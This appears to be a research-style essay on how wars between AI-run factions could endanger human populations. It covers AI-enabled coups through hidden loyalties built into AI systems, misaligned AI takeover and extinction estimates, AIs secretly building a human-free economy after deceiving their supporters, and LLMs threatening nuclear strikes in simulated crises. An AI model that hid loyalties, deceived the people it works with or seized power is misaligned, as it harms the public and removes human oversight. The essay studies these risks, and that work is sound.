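Attacking a faction's leadership stops being worthwhile once it has enough members. Consider an attacker that must strike every principal at once, before survivors can hide, with an independent 80% chance of killing each one. If destroying the whole leadership is worth 1,000 points to the attacker and each attempt uses up 10, an attack on ten principals has an expected gain of 107 points and uses up 100, so it is worthwhile. With eleven principals, the expected gain falls to 86 points and the attempts use up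 110, so it is not. Expanding the leadership from one person to ten therefore puts nine more people in danger, although expanding it to twenty may leave nobody in danger. The number needed for safety is larger if the attacker values victory more highly or has cheaper weapons.

The calculation also assumes that one principal's death doesn't make another's more likely. Khamenei died in a meeting with other officials. If all five principals attend the same meeting and one bomb has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone there, the chance of losing them all is 0.8 instead of 0.33. Or suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a traitor reveals every principal's hiding place and the attacker kills them all. The chance of losing all twenty principals then rises from 1 percent to 11 percent, and recruiting another twenty would hardly reduce it.

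Shared authority also makes capture more dangerous. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of capturing each principal, and any one of them can order the AI to surrender, the attacker's chance of capturing at least one is 67 percent with five principals and 99 percent with twenty. Requiring three of the five to agree to a surrender cuts the risk to about 6 percent. But if the AI also needs approval from three of the original five to keep fighting, the attacker can stop it by killing any three. With an 80 percent chance of killing each principal, the attacker has a 94 percent chance of killing at least three.

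### How few principals there could be

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking could replace the soldiers and civil servants that even dictators now depend on. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI.

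They describe three routes to such a coup, which would leave different people in charge:

- A head of state or other institutional leader makes the AI workforce loyal to him personally. The faction then has one principal, and everybody knows who he is.
- Someone builds hidden loyalties into AI systems that others will use. The president and generals appear to be in command, but the real principal could be an executive or engineer whom the public has never heard of.
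- A few people gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. The faction might then have several principals, all within one company or government agency.

A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that the number of people needed for a coup is already falling. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and the post claims that once similar models spread, a small group could disrupt important computer systems at a politically useful moment. This seems plausible, but running a country afterwards is much harder than disrupting its government, and still takes many people.

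These arguments concern what could happen if nobody prevents it. A government that automated while its legislature and courts still worked might require many people to approve military orders. This would make a coup or a successful decapitation strike harder. But an attacker might still target the legislators, who often meet in one building.

If one person controlled an automated faction, an enemy trying to eliminate its leadership would gain nothing by killing the other citizens. Those citizens would be safer from this kind of attack than citizens who shared control, unless their ruler hid among them. A dictator with a bunker under a hospital, for example, would endanger hundreds of patients who had no say in running the faction.

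Hidden loyalties could again put more people in danger. Suppose an attacker knows that an AI system secretly serves one of 30 executives, officials and engineers but can't tell which. If the attacker tries to kill all 30, with an 80 percent chance of killing each, the chance of killing the person the AI serves is still 80 percent. On average, 24 people would die, at least 23 of whom had no authority over the AI.

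## Populations as hostages in threats between AI systems

An enemy that can attack the people an AI system serves may gain more by threatening them than by killing them. As with other threats against civilians, this can work whether or not anyone depends on the victims' labor, but only if the AI system will give something up to keep them from harm. It may do so because its developers trained it to, or because it serves a government that wants its citizens alive.

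If only one side cares about people, only that side can be coerced by threats against them. Suppose a defender's AI system protects two million people, and the attacker is an AI system that acts for itself and is indifferent to everyone. The attacker can threaten the defender's cities unless it is given mines or power stations. It can even threaten people in territory it already controls, if the defender cares about them too. Threatening people in return wouldn't work, so the defender has to threaten something the attacker values, such as its data centers, much as American planners decided to threaten what Soviet leaders valued.

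A defender could make hostage threats useless against its AI system by building it not to care about people, but the system would then have no reason to protect them. A system that does care could pretend not to, but an attacker might test this by killing a few people and watching how it responds.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) draws on game theory and international relations to set out a research program for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. One puzzle in this field is why anyone would carry out a threat after the other side refuses to give in.

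### One city and one power station

Suppose the attacker demands a power station worth 40 points to either side and threatens to destroy a city of 100,000 people. The defender's AI system counts the loss of the city as 100 points. If the attacker carried out the threat, it would lose 10 points through missiles used and retaliation.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
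| The defender pays | +40 | −40 |
| The defender refuses and the attacker destroys the city | −10 | −100 |

Once the defender has refused the attacker's demand, destroying the city leaves the attacker worse off. The attacker therefore has to convince the defender beforehand that it would destroy the city anyway, perhaps by giving an AI system control of its missiles, with fixed instructions that the defender can inspect.

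An attacker that expects the defender to pay will make the threat and gain 40 points. If it knows that the defender never pays, it leaves the city alone, because it would expect to lose 10 points by making the threat. If it is unsure, it makes the threat whenever it puts the chance of payment above 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, the expected gain (20 percent of 40) equals the expected loss (80 percent of 10).

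The attacker destroys the city when either side wrongly suspects the other of bluffing. Suppose the defender has committed never to give in, but the attacker suspects a bluff and puts the chance that it will give in at 50 percent. The attacker's expected gain is 15 points, so it makes the threat. The defender refuses, and 100,000 people die for nothing. The same can happen if a defender that would have given in refuses because it thinks the attacker is bluffing.

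A policy of refusal may be good for the defender but bad for the residents. Suppose many attackers consider this threat. If the defender always pays, it loses 40 points to each attacker. If it always refuses, one attacker in ten still wrongly expects payment, makes the threat and destroys the city, which is worth 100 points to the defender, for an average loss of 10 points per attacker. But nobody dies if the defender pays, so the residents might well prefer a faction that does, at least while it still has power stations to hand over.

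Refusal also has to come before the attacker commits, because a defender's policy deters nothing if the attacker has already locked in its threat when it learns of the policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its agenda on bargaining, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource and find out too late that the other has done the same. The center's paper *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that letting AI systems read each other's code wouldn't necessarily help, because it could make aggressive commitments more believable as well as cooperative ones.

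### Giving the attacker something harmless to threaten

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a defender gives its AI system so that attackers will threaten that goal instead of people. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere unless she pays him. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

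In the city example, the defender could design its AI system to count missiles fired into an empty desert as a loss of 100 points, the same as losing the city. The attacker can then demand the power station by threatening the desert. If the attacker also loses 10 points by firing into the desert, it will make threats in the same situations as before, and the defender's AI system will give in or refuse as before. But if someone makes a mistake and the attacker fires, the missiles will hit the desert instead of the city.

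This doesn't stop extortion, and the defender may still lose its power station. It also works only if the AI system treats the desert as a serious loss. If the system reasoned that nobody lives there and started refusing demands more often, the attacker would go back to threatening the city.

### Why an attacker might still threaten the city

Firing into a desert would probably provoke less retaliation than destroying a city, so the attacker might lose less by doing it. In the table, the attacker is assumed to see a 50 percent chance of payment whichever target it threatens, so its expected gain from threatening the city is 15 points.

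| Attacker's cost of firing into the desert | Expected gain from threatening the desert | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | Threatens the desert, and does so even at a 10 percent chance of payment |
| 10 | 15 | Has no preference between the two |
| 20 | 10 | Threatens the city |

In the first row, the residents are safer, but the defender will face more extortion. In the last row, the surrogate goal achieves nothing. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. This is hard because the attacker may be the only one who knows how much it fears retaliation or damage to its reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically.

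Even if the attacker would lose the same amount by carrying out either threat, it could still choose to threaten the city. To discourage this, the defender could make its AI system slightly less willing to give in when the city is the target. If the chance of giving in fell to 45 percent for the city and stayed at 50 percent for the desert, the attacker would expect to gain 12.5 points from threatening the city and 15 from threatening the desert. But an attacker that didn't know about the surrogate goal, or didn't believe in it, might still threaten the city, and the defender would then be more likely to let the city be destroyed.

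Convincing an attacker that the AI system has a surrogate goal is difficult, because once the system has the goal, it has a reason to hide it from attackers who could use it. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start. An attacker might also threaten the city and the desert together to increase the pressure. To address this, Baumann proposes a surrogate goal against which threats can grow without limit, so that an attacker who wants a bigger threat can threaten to fire more missiles into the desert.

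The surrogate goal should affect only threats. An AI system with the goal of preventing all explosions in deserts might waste resources trying to stop another country's missile tests. Limiting the goal to threats avoids this, but the system then has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

Several defenders may care about the same people. Suppose three factions all want to protect a city, but each has a different surrogate goal, such as protecting its own patch of desert. Threatening the city puts pressure on all three, while threatening one patch of desert affects only one faction. An attacker that wants something from all of them may therefore prefer to threaten the city. The factions could agree on a shared surrogate goal, but each might be tempted to choose a different one to avoid threats aimed at the others.

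Surrogate goals also do nothing against an attacker that wants the residents dead or gone for some other reason, such as taking their land.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each government leaves the decision to a representative, who can either send the army to claim the desert or hold back.

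| | Country 2 claims the desert | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 claims the desert** | War: −3 each | Country 1 gets 2, Country 2 gets 0 |
| **Country 1 holds back** | Country 1 gets 0, Country 2 gets 2 | 1 each |

The governments can't predict what their representatives will do, and war is possible. They can improve their prospects in three steps:

1. Each government tells its representative not to raise an army. The representative may still claim the desert, but only by sending the country's leader.
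2. Each government tells its representative to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war worth −3.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other government has given the same one.

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claim the desert, two leaders arrive without armies, nobody dies, and each country actually gets 1 point.

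Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one prediction under which each representative would claim the desert a quarter of the time, so both would claim it one time in 16. The change would then raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to accept that prediction, because under any other prediction the change would still leave them at least as well off.

Disarmament requires checking that both sides obey. A country that secretly kept its army would gain 5 points against an unarmed neighbor, which would lose 5. Factions whose factories can build combat robots in a few days would find such cheating hard to rule out.

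A safe Pareto improvement may make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a version of Chicken in which two players lose 9 points each if neither swerves. In their example, the players agree to replace that outcome with a lottery, which reduces the average loss to 2 points each. Working out the odds shows that they still crash 5 times in 12. If the crash stood for the destruction of two cities, the residents would want a lower risk. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that in randomly generated games, such agreements are possible much more often if the players can pay each other.

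Agents could also agree to bargain but accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as another safe Pareto improvement, though each side would still have a motive to rig the simulation, as Gartzke's argument about simulated wars implies. The Center also worries that a side may demand more once failed bargaining is less dangerous, and that two sides may insist on different improvements and fight over them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each side would choose to take part. One condition is that each can verify how the other would have behaved if it had made a different commitment, which would be hard for enemies to do.

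### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

The first experiments with surrogate goals in language models used threats against businesses and individuals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to both threats equally often.

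Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Further training of GPT-3.5 worked much better, as did a method with three separate steps, in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. The input to the last step doesn't include the fact that the real threat was harmless, so it gives the model no reason to treat the threat less seriously. A variant with extra training for the translation step also worked.

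In a later test of 1,216 situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behavior by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the further training.

These results show that developers can make a model respond similarly to two kinds of threat, but not that an attacker would choose the harmless kind, because no attacker in the experiment had a choice. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Until the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models tended never to give in to threats, and many gave in to pointless ones.

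### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models often threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which would presumably destroy cities. Claude made such threats in 64 percent of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36 percent and Gemini in 29 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen.

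The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats or strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. If real AI systems behaved like this, holding a population hostage would rarely win anything and would often make the war worse.

The models were playing a game in which nobody could die, so their refusals are weak evidence of what a system trained to protect a real city would give up to save it. Their behavior also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

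*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* put nine models in charge of a nuclear-armed country whose rival had no nuclear weapons, and varied the language of the instructions. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model that launches missiles in a game might therefore refuse in a real crisis, unless the faction using it had trained it not to refuse.

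## Populations as obstacles or as possible makers of rival AI

A hostage is worth keeping alive only while somebody will give something up for her safety. If nobody will, and nobody needs her work, an AI system acting for itself gets nothing from her. AI researchers disagree about whether it would then leave her alone, because she takes up land and energy that it could use and might help build a rival AI system.

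Most of this debate is about a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems (ones that act against their developers' intentions) seize practically all power. In a war between several factions, nobody has all the power yet, and some of the arguments lead to different conclusions.

### Resources and rivals

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about extinction from AI for many years. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave two reasons for thinking that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if it were completely indifferent to people.

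One is that living things contain energy, which a superintelligence could use to expand faster and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Soares recalled (without rechecking) that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The superintelligence would probably also surround the sun with solar collectors, and Earth would freeze. There is far more energy elsewhere in the universe, but Soares replied that the AI can take Earth's as well, as long as collecting it yields more energy than it uses.

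Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to threaten the first. The first could try to prevent this by watching everyone, but Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring those who are trying to hide.

If people freeze because the AI's solar collectors have taken their sunlight, their deaths are incidental, since the collectors would work just as well around an empty planet. Killing people to stop them from building a rival AI is targeting. Burning their bodies for fuel would be targeting too, but people make up only about a ten-thousandth of the biosphere's mass, so it's hard to believe anyone would attack them for that.

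Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the resource argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests for the land.

### How little the AI would gain

In a reply to Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing people would increase the AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month, which hardly matters if the AI goes on to use the resources of many galaxies.

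A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. If an AI system cared about people even that much, it would let them live. By the same reasoning, a slight dislike of people could be enough for it to kill them. For Christiano, the main question is whether the AI would care at all, and whether it would be for or against people. He finds it plausible that the chance of it caring a little is as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

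He argued similarly about rivals, saying that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take little energy compared with the energy in that person's food.

Soares answered that his post was only about a truly indifferent AI, and that he hadn't thought much about one that cared a little. He also doubted that such caring would save anyone, because an AI that liked something about humans might replace them with a version it liked better.

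In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of the AI's income. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, which Arnault won't send you just because you ask. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a small favor is bound to be granted, but a weaker one to Christiano, since a billionaire who ignores a stranger's letter might still pay $77 to avoid killing her.

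Yudkowsky and Soares address Christiano's point more directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website. They admit that people care slightly about all kinds of odd things, but mostly expect that AI systems won't pick up a preference from every idea in their training data. They also argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Christiano's numbers don't settle these questions, but they make the fuel in the biosphere look like a poor reason for an AI to kill everybody, unless it is in a hurry or has an enemy.

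### Greenblatt's guesses about a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50 percent of people will die on average, and that there is about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He counts some things as death that most people wouldn't, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent until they are effectively a different person.

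| Cause | Greenblatt's guess, given a takeover | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining or keeping power | About 25 percent of people die on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction, unless industrial expansion causes extinction | Mostly targeting |
| Industrial expansion | About 30 percent of people die on average, with a 15 percent chance of extinction | Mostly incidental harm |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | An 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction | Targeting |

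The causes overlap, so the rows can't just be summed. To combine them, Greenblatt starts with the 25 percent chance that everyone dies. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

The labels in the last column are approximate. A failed attempt to seize power might kill bystanders whom nobody wanted dead. Boiling the oceans to cool factories would kill people incidentally, but an AI that kills the residents of a building site because they won't leave is targeting them. With those exceptions, about three-fifths of the extinction risk in these figures comes from industrial expansion by an AI that doesn't need anyone dead.

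Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends heavily on Christiano's argument. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, perhaps because it cares a little or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive won't be enough. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion, and somewhat more once he allows for stronger motives.

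These are guesses by one person, who calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt had earlier put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three. He had put the chance that more than 99 percent of people would die at 50 percent, and later lowered it to perhaps 20 percent without evidence from an actual takeover.

MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. Greenblatt's 25 percent is conditional on a takeover and MIRI's figure is not, so the two aren't directly comparable. But if MIRI expects extinction to come through a takeover, its figure given a takeover must be at least as high, so the two estimates still disagree.

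These numbers are not forecasts for a war between automated factions, because Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have already won. In a war, some factions might be governments with citizens to protect, and even an AI system acting for itself would have to consider its enemies before it turned to the oceans.

### When a month matters

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share. Greenblatt also lists cases where a small motive to spare people might not be enough, and one such case is an industrial race between AI systems that can't coordinate.

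Suppose two AI factions, A and B, are the same size and each doubles every month. A stops expanding for a month to keep the air breathable, while B continues and becomes twice as large as A. If they doubled once a year, the same pause would leave B about 6 percent larger. A would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by pausing if it had no rivals anywhere in the universe.

Neither faction would fall behind if both stopped building for a month, so people's survival could depend on whether the two AI systems trust each other to stop, since either could cheat by building factories underground. The harm to people in such a race is still incidental, but that doesn't make them more likely to survive.

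Growing numbers of AI systems could crowd people out even without a war. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems stay aligned partly because of a benefit they get from people. As the systems multiply, each gets less of that benefit, and alignment eventually disappears. If the systems can also outgrow humans without the benefit, the human population falls to zero. This result depends on the model's assumptions, which may not hold for real systems.

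Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race matters less, and people would face one AI with no rivals. Another commenter in the same discussion thought several competing AI groups were plausible, but expected them to cooperate against humanity, as colonial powers did while constantly fighting one another.

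### Win people over or remove them

Colonial history also supports a more hopeful conclusion, that warring factions may court a population while each fears it could join the other. In eighteenth-century North America, Britain and France both gave Native nations gifts and weapons because each wanted them as allies against the other. After Britain defeated France, the nations no longer had a rival empire to join, and their alliance was worth less to Britain. General Jeffery Amherst cut back the gifts, and several nations went to war with Britain in 1763.

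People who do no work could still help one side in a war between machines, for example by hiding its equipment or giving it a password.

Suppose faction A values winning the war at 1,000 points. The people of one city are likely to help faction B, and killing them would lose A 20 points through missiles used and retaliation. On these numbers, A gains from killing them only if preventing their help raises its chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points.

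| A's position | Reduction in A's chance of winning | Expected loss to A | Result of killing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost total control | 0.1 percentage points | 1 point | A loses 19 points |
| Clearly ahead | 1 percentage point | 10 points | A loses 10 points |
| Close contest | 5 percentage points | 50 points | A gains 30 points |

In a close contest, A could also try to win the residents over. If they switched sides, they would stop helping B and add 5 percentage points to A's chance of winning, for a total gain to A of 100 points. If courting them uses up 30 points and A has time for only one approach, courting is better than killing if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A faction the residents already hate would be less likely to win them over, and so more likely to choose killing.

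Greenblatt argues that in a takeover, weaker AI systems are likely to kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to secure power otherwise. But he also says that killing fewer people might help an AI system keep human allies during a transitional period. He adds that the more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death, for instance through a pandemic. This is a reason to worry about wars with many factions, since a single faction could release a virus.

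Soares could object that the table makes a dominant AI look too safe. If victory means controlling the whole future, it might be worth a billion points instead of 1,000. A 0.1 percentage point risk from the residents would then be worth a million points, and A would give up 20 to remove it. But A would also give up 20, or even 2,000, to post guards. At those stakes, the points lost to either policy hardly matter, and A's choice depends on whether guarding the residents works as well as killing them. If it works nearly as well, a little concern for the residents would be enough to save them. If the residents can fool the guards, Soares's argument is much stronger.

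### Who would fear a new AI

A rival AI built by people would be a new faction, and some existing factions would object to it more than others. If faction A is beating faction B, A wants nothing to change, but B might welcome a third side, or even give engineers in A's territory the chips to create one. A would then be targeting the same engineers that B was supporting.

Killing everyone who might build an AI is also an inefficient way to stop them. Training an advanced system currently takes large data centers, which are easier to find than people who know how to build one. A faction that controls the chips and electricity can stop engineers from training an AI without killing them. It also doesn't have to decide who is clever enough to be dangerous, a group that could include any child able to learn mathematics. Controlling the chips would be less reliable if people could steal a finished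 system and run it on ordinary computers, or if better methods made training much cheaper. A rival AI would then depend more on knowledge than on hardware, and people with that knowledge would be in more danger than everyone else.

### Competing for people's output

Rival AI systems might restrain one another without caring about people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses standard economics to argue that a superintelligence that wants people's property won't necessarily take everything, even if it places no value on human welfare and is too strong to punish.

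In his example, people produce zinc. If a local AI takes all of it, they move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, and the local AI gets less from then on. It does better by "skimming", or taking little enough that they are willing to stay. Suppose stealing everything brings 100 points this year and 10 in each later year, while skimming brings 40 every year. The AI will skim if it values a point next year at more than two-thirds of a point now.

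Thompson finds that people have some protection even when they can't flee. A patient AI with no rivals will tax people instead of ruining them, because they produce more if they keep some of the proceeds. An AI that expects only one chance to take their zinc may have to pay in advance, since it can't steal what nobody has produced yet. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that doesn't care about the future.

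All of these protections depend on human output. Thompson argues that people could be worth employing even if the AI were better at every job, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. This argument holds if the AI's capacity is limited, but the AI could build a cheap robot to dig zinc instead of employing a person. Soares compares workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car replaced them. If feeding a worker takes land that could power ten robots, a faction that wants zinc will prefer the robots.

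Once the local AI no longer depends on people's output, it loses no income when they move to a rival. During a war, it might even have a reason to shoot people at the border, since those who leave could tell the enemy what they know. Competition would still help people who have something else to offer, such as information or loyalty, but a farmer with only her harvest to offer would lose her bargaining power.

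### Five stories about everyone dying

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, sorts the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing. The five categories are killing that no one intends and killing intended by states, by institutions, by individuals and by AI systems. Each category has an invented story, which is meant to show that it could happen and is not a forecast. War matters in several of the stories.

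- In the unintentional story, machines cover farmland with solar panels because that is more profitable than growing food. Most people starve, and machines kill those who rebel "as pests".
- In the story about states, governments program their drones with red lines and automatic responses. Each attack crosses another line, and leaders can't back down without looking weak. The drones keep fighting even as the people they were supposed to defend die out.
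- In the story about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a deadly disease after vaccinating its staff, hoping to trade the vaccine for their safety. The bargaining fails.
- In the story about individuals, small groups that want humanity gone practice in simulated worlds before attacking the real one.

Critch and Tsimerman call a catastrophe intentional if it began with an intention to kill anyone, even if most of the deaths were side effects. They borrow this from criminal law, where a murderer is also responsible for the deaths of bystanders. This definition suits a study of who should be stopped, but it can obscure the difference between targeting people and harming them incidentally. The company with the vaccine is targeting people, since its bargaining position depends on the danger they are in. The drones in the second story might be aiming at other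 drones, and whether civilians were targets would depend on what the governments programmed the drones to attack.

The story about AI systems comes closest to describing a war in which people are recruits. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of people, but fewer than half, accept them as a government. These supporters, who include employees of the company that built some of the robots, fight everyone else and win with the AI systems' help. The survivors have pleasant lives for a time, and some fall in love with AI systems designed to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the two ruling AI systems secretly build an economy that runs without people. When it is ready, they use the biosphere, including their former supporters, as raw material.

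The AI systems in this story did need their supporters, but the supporters wrongly assumed this would last. While the war was still undecided, they might have done better to demand something the AI systems couldn't take back after winning, such as control of the chip factories. But an AI system that expected to win without their help would have had little reason to agree.
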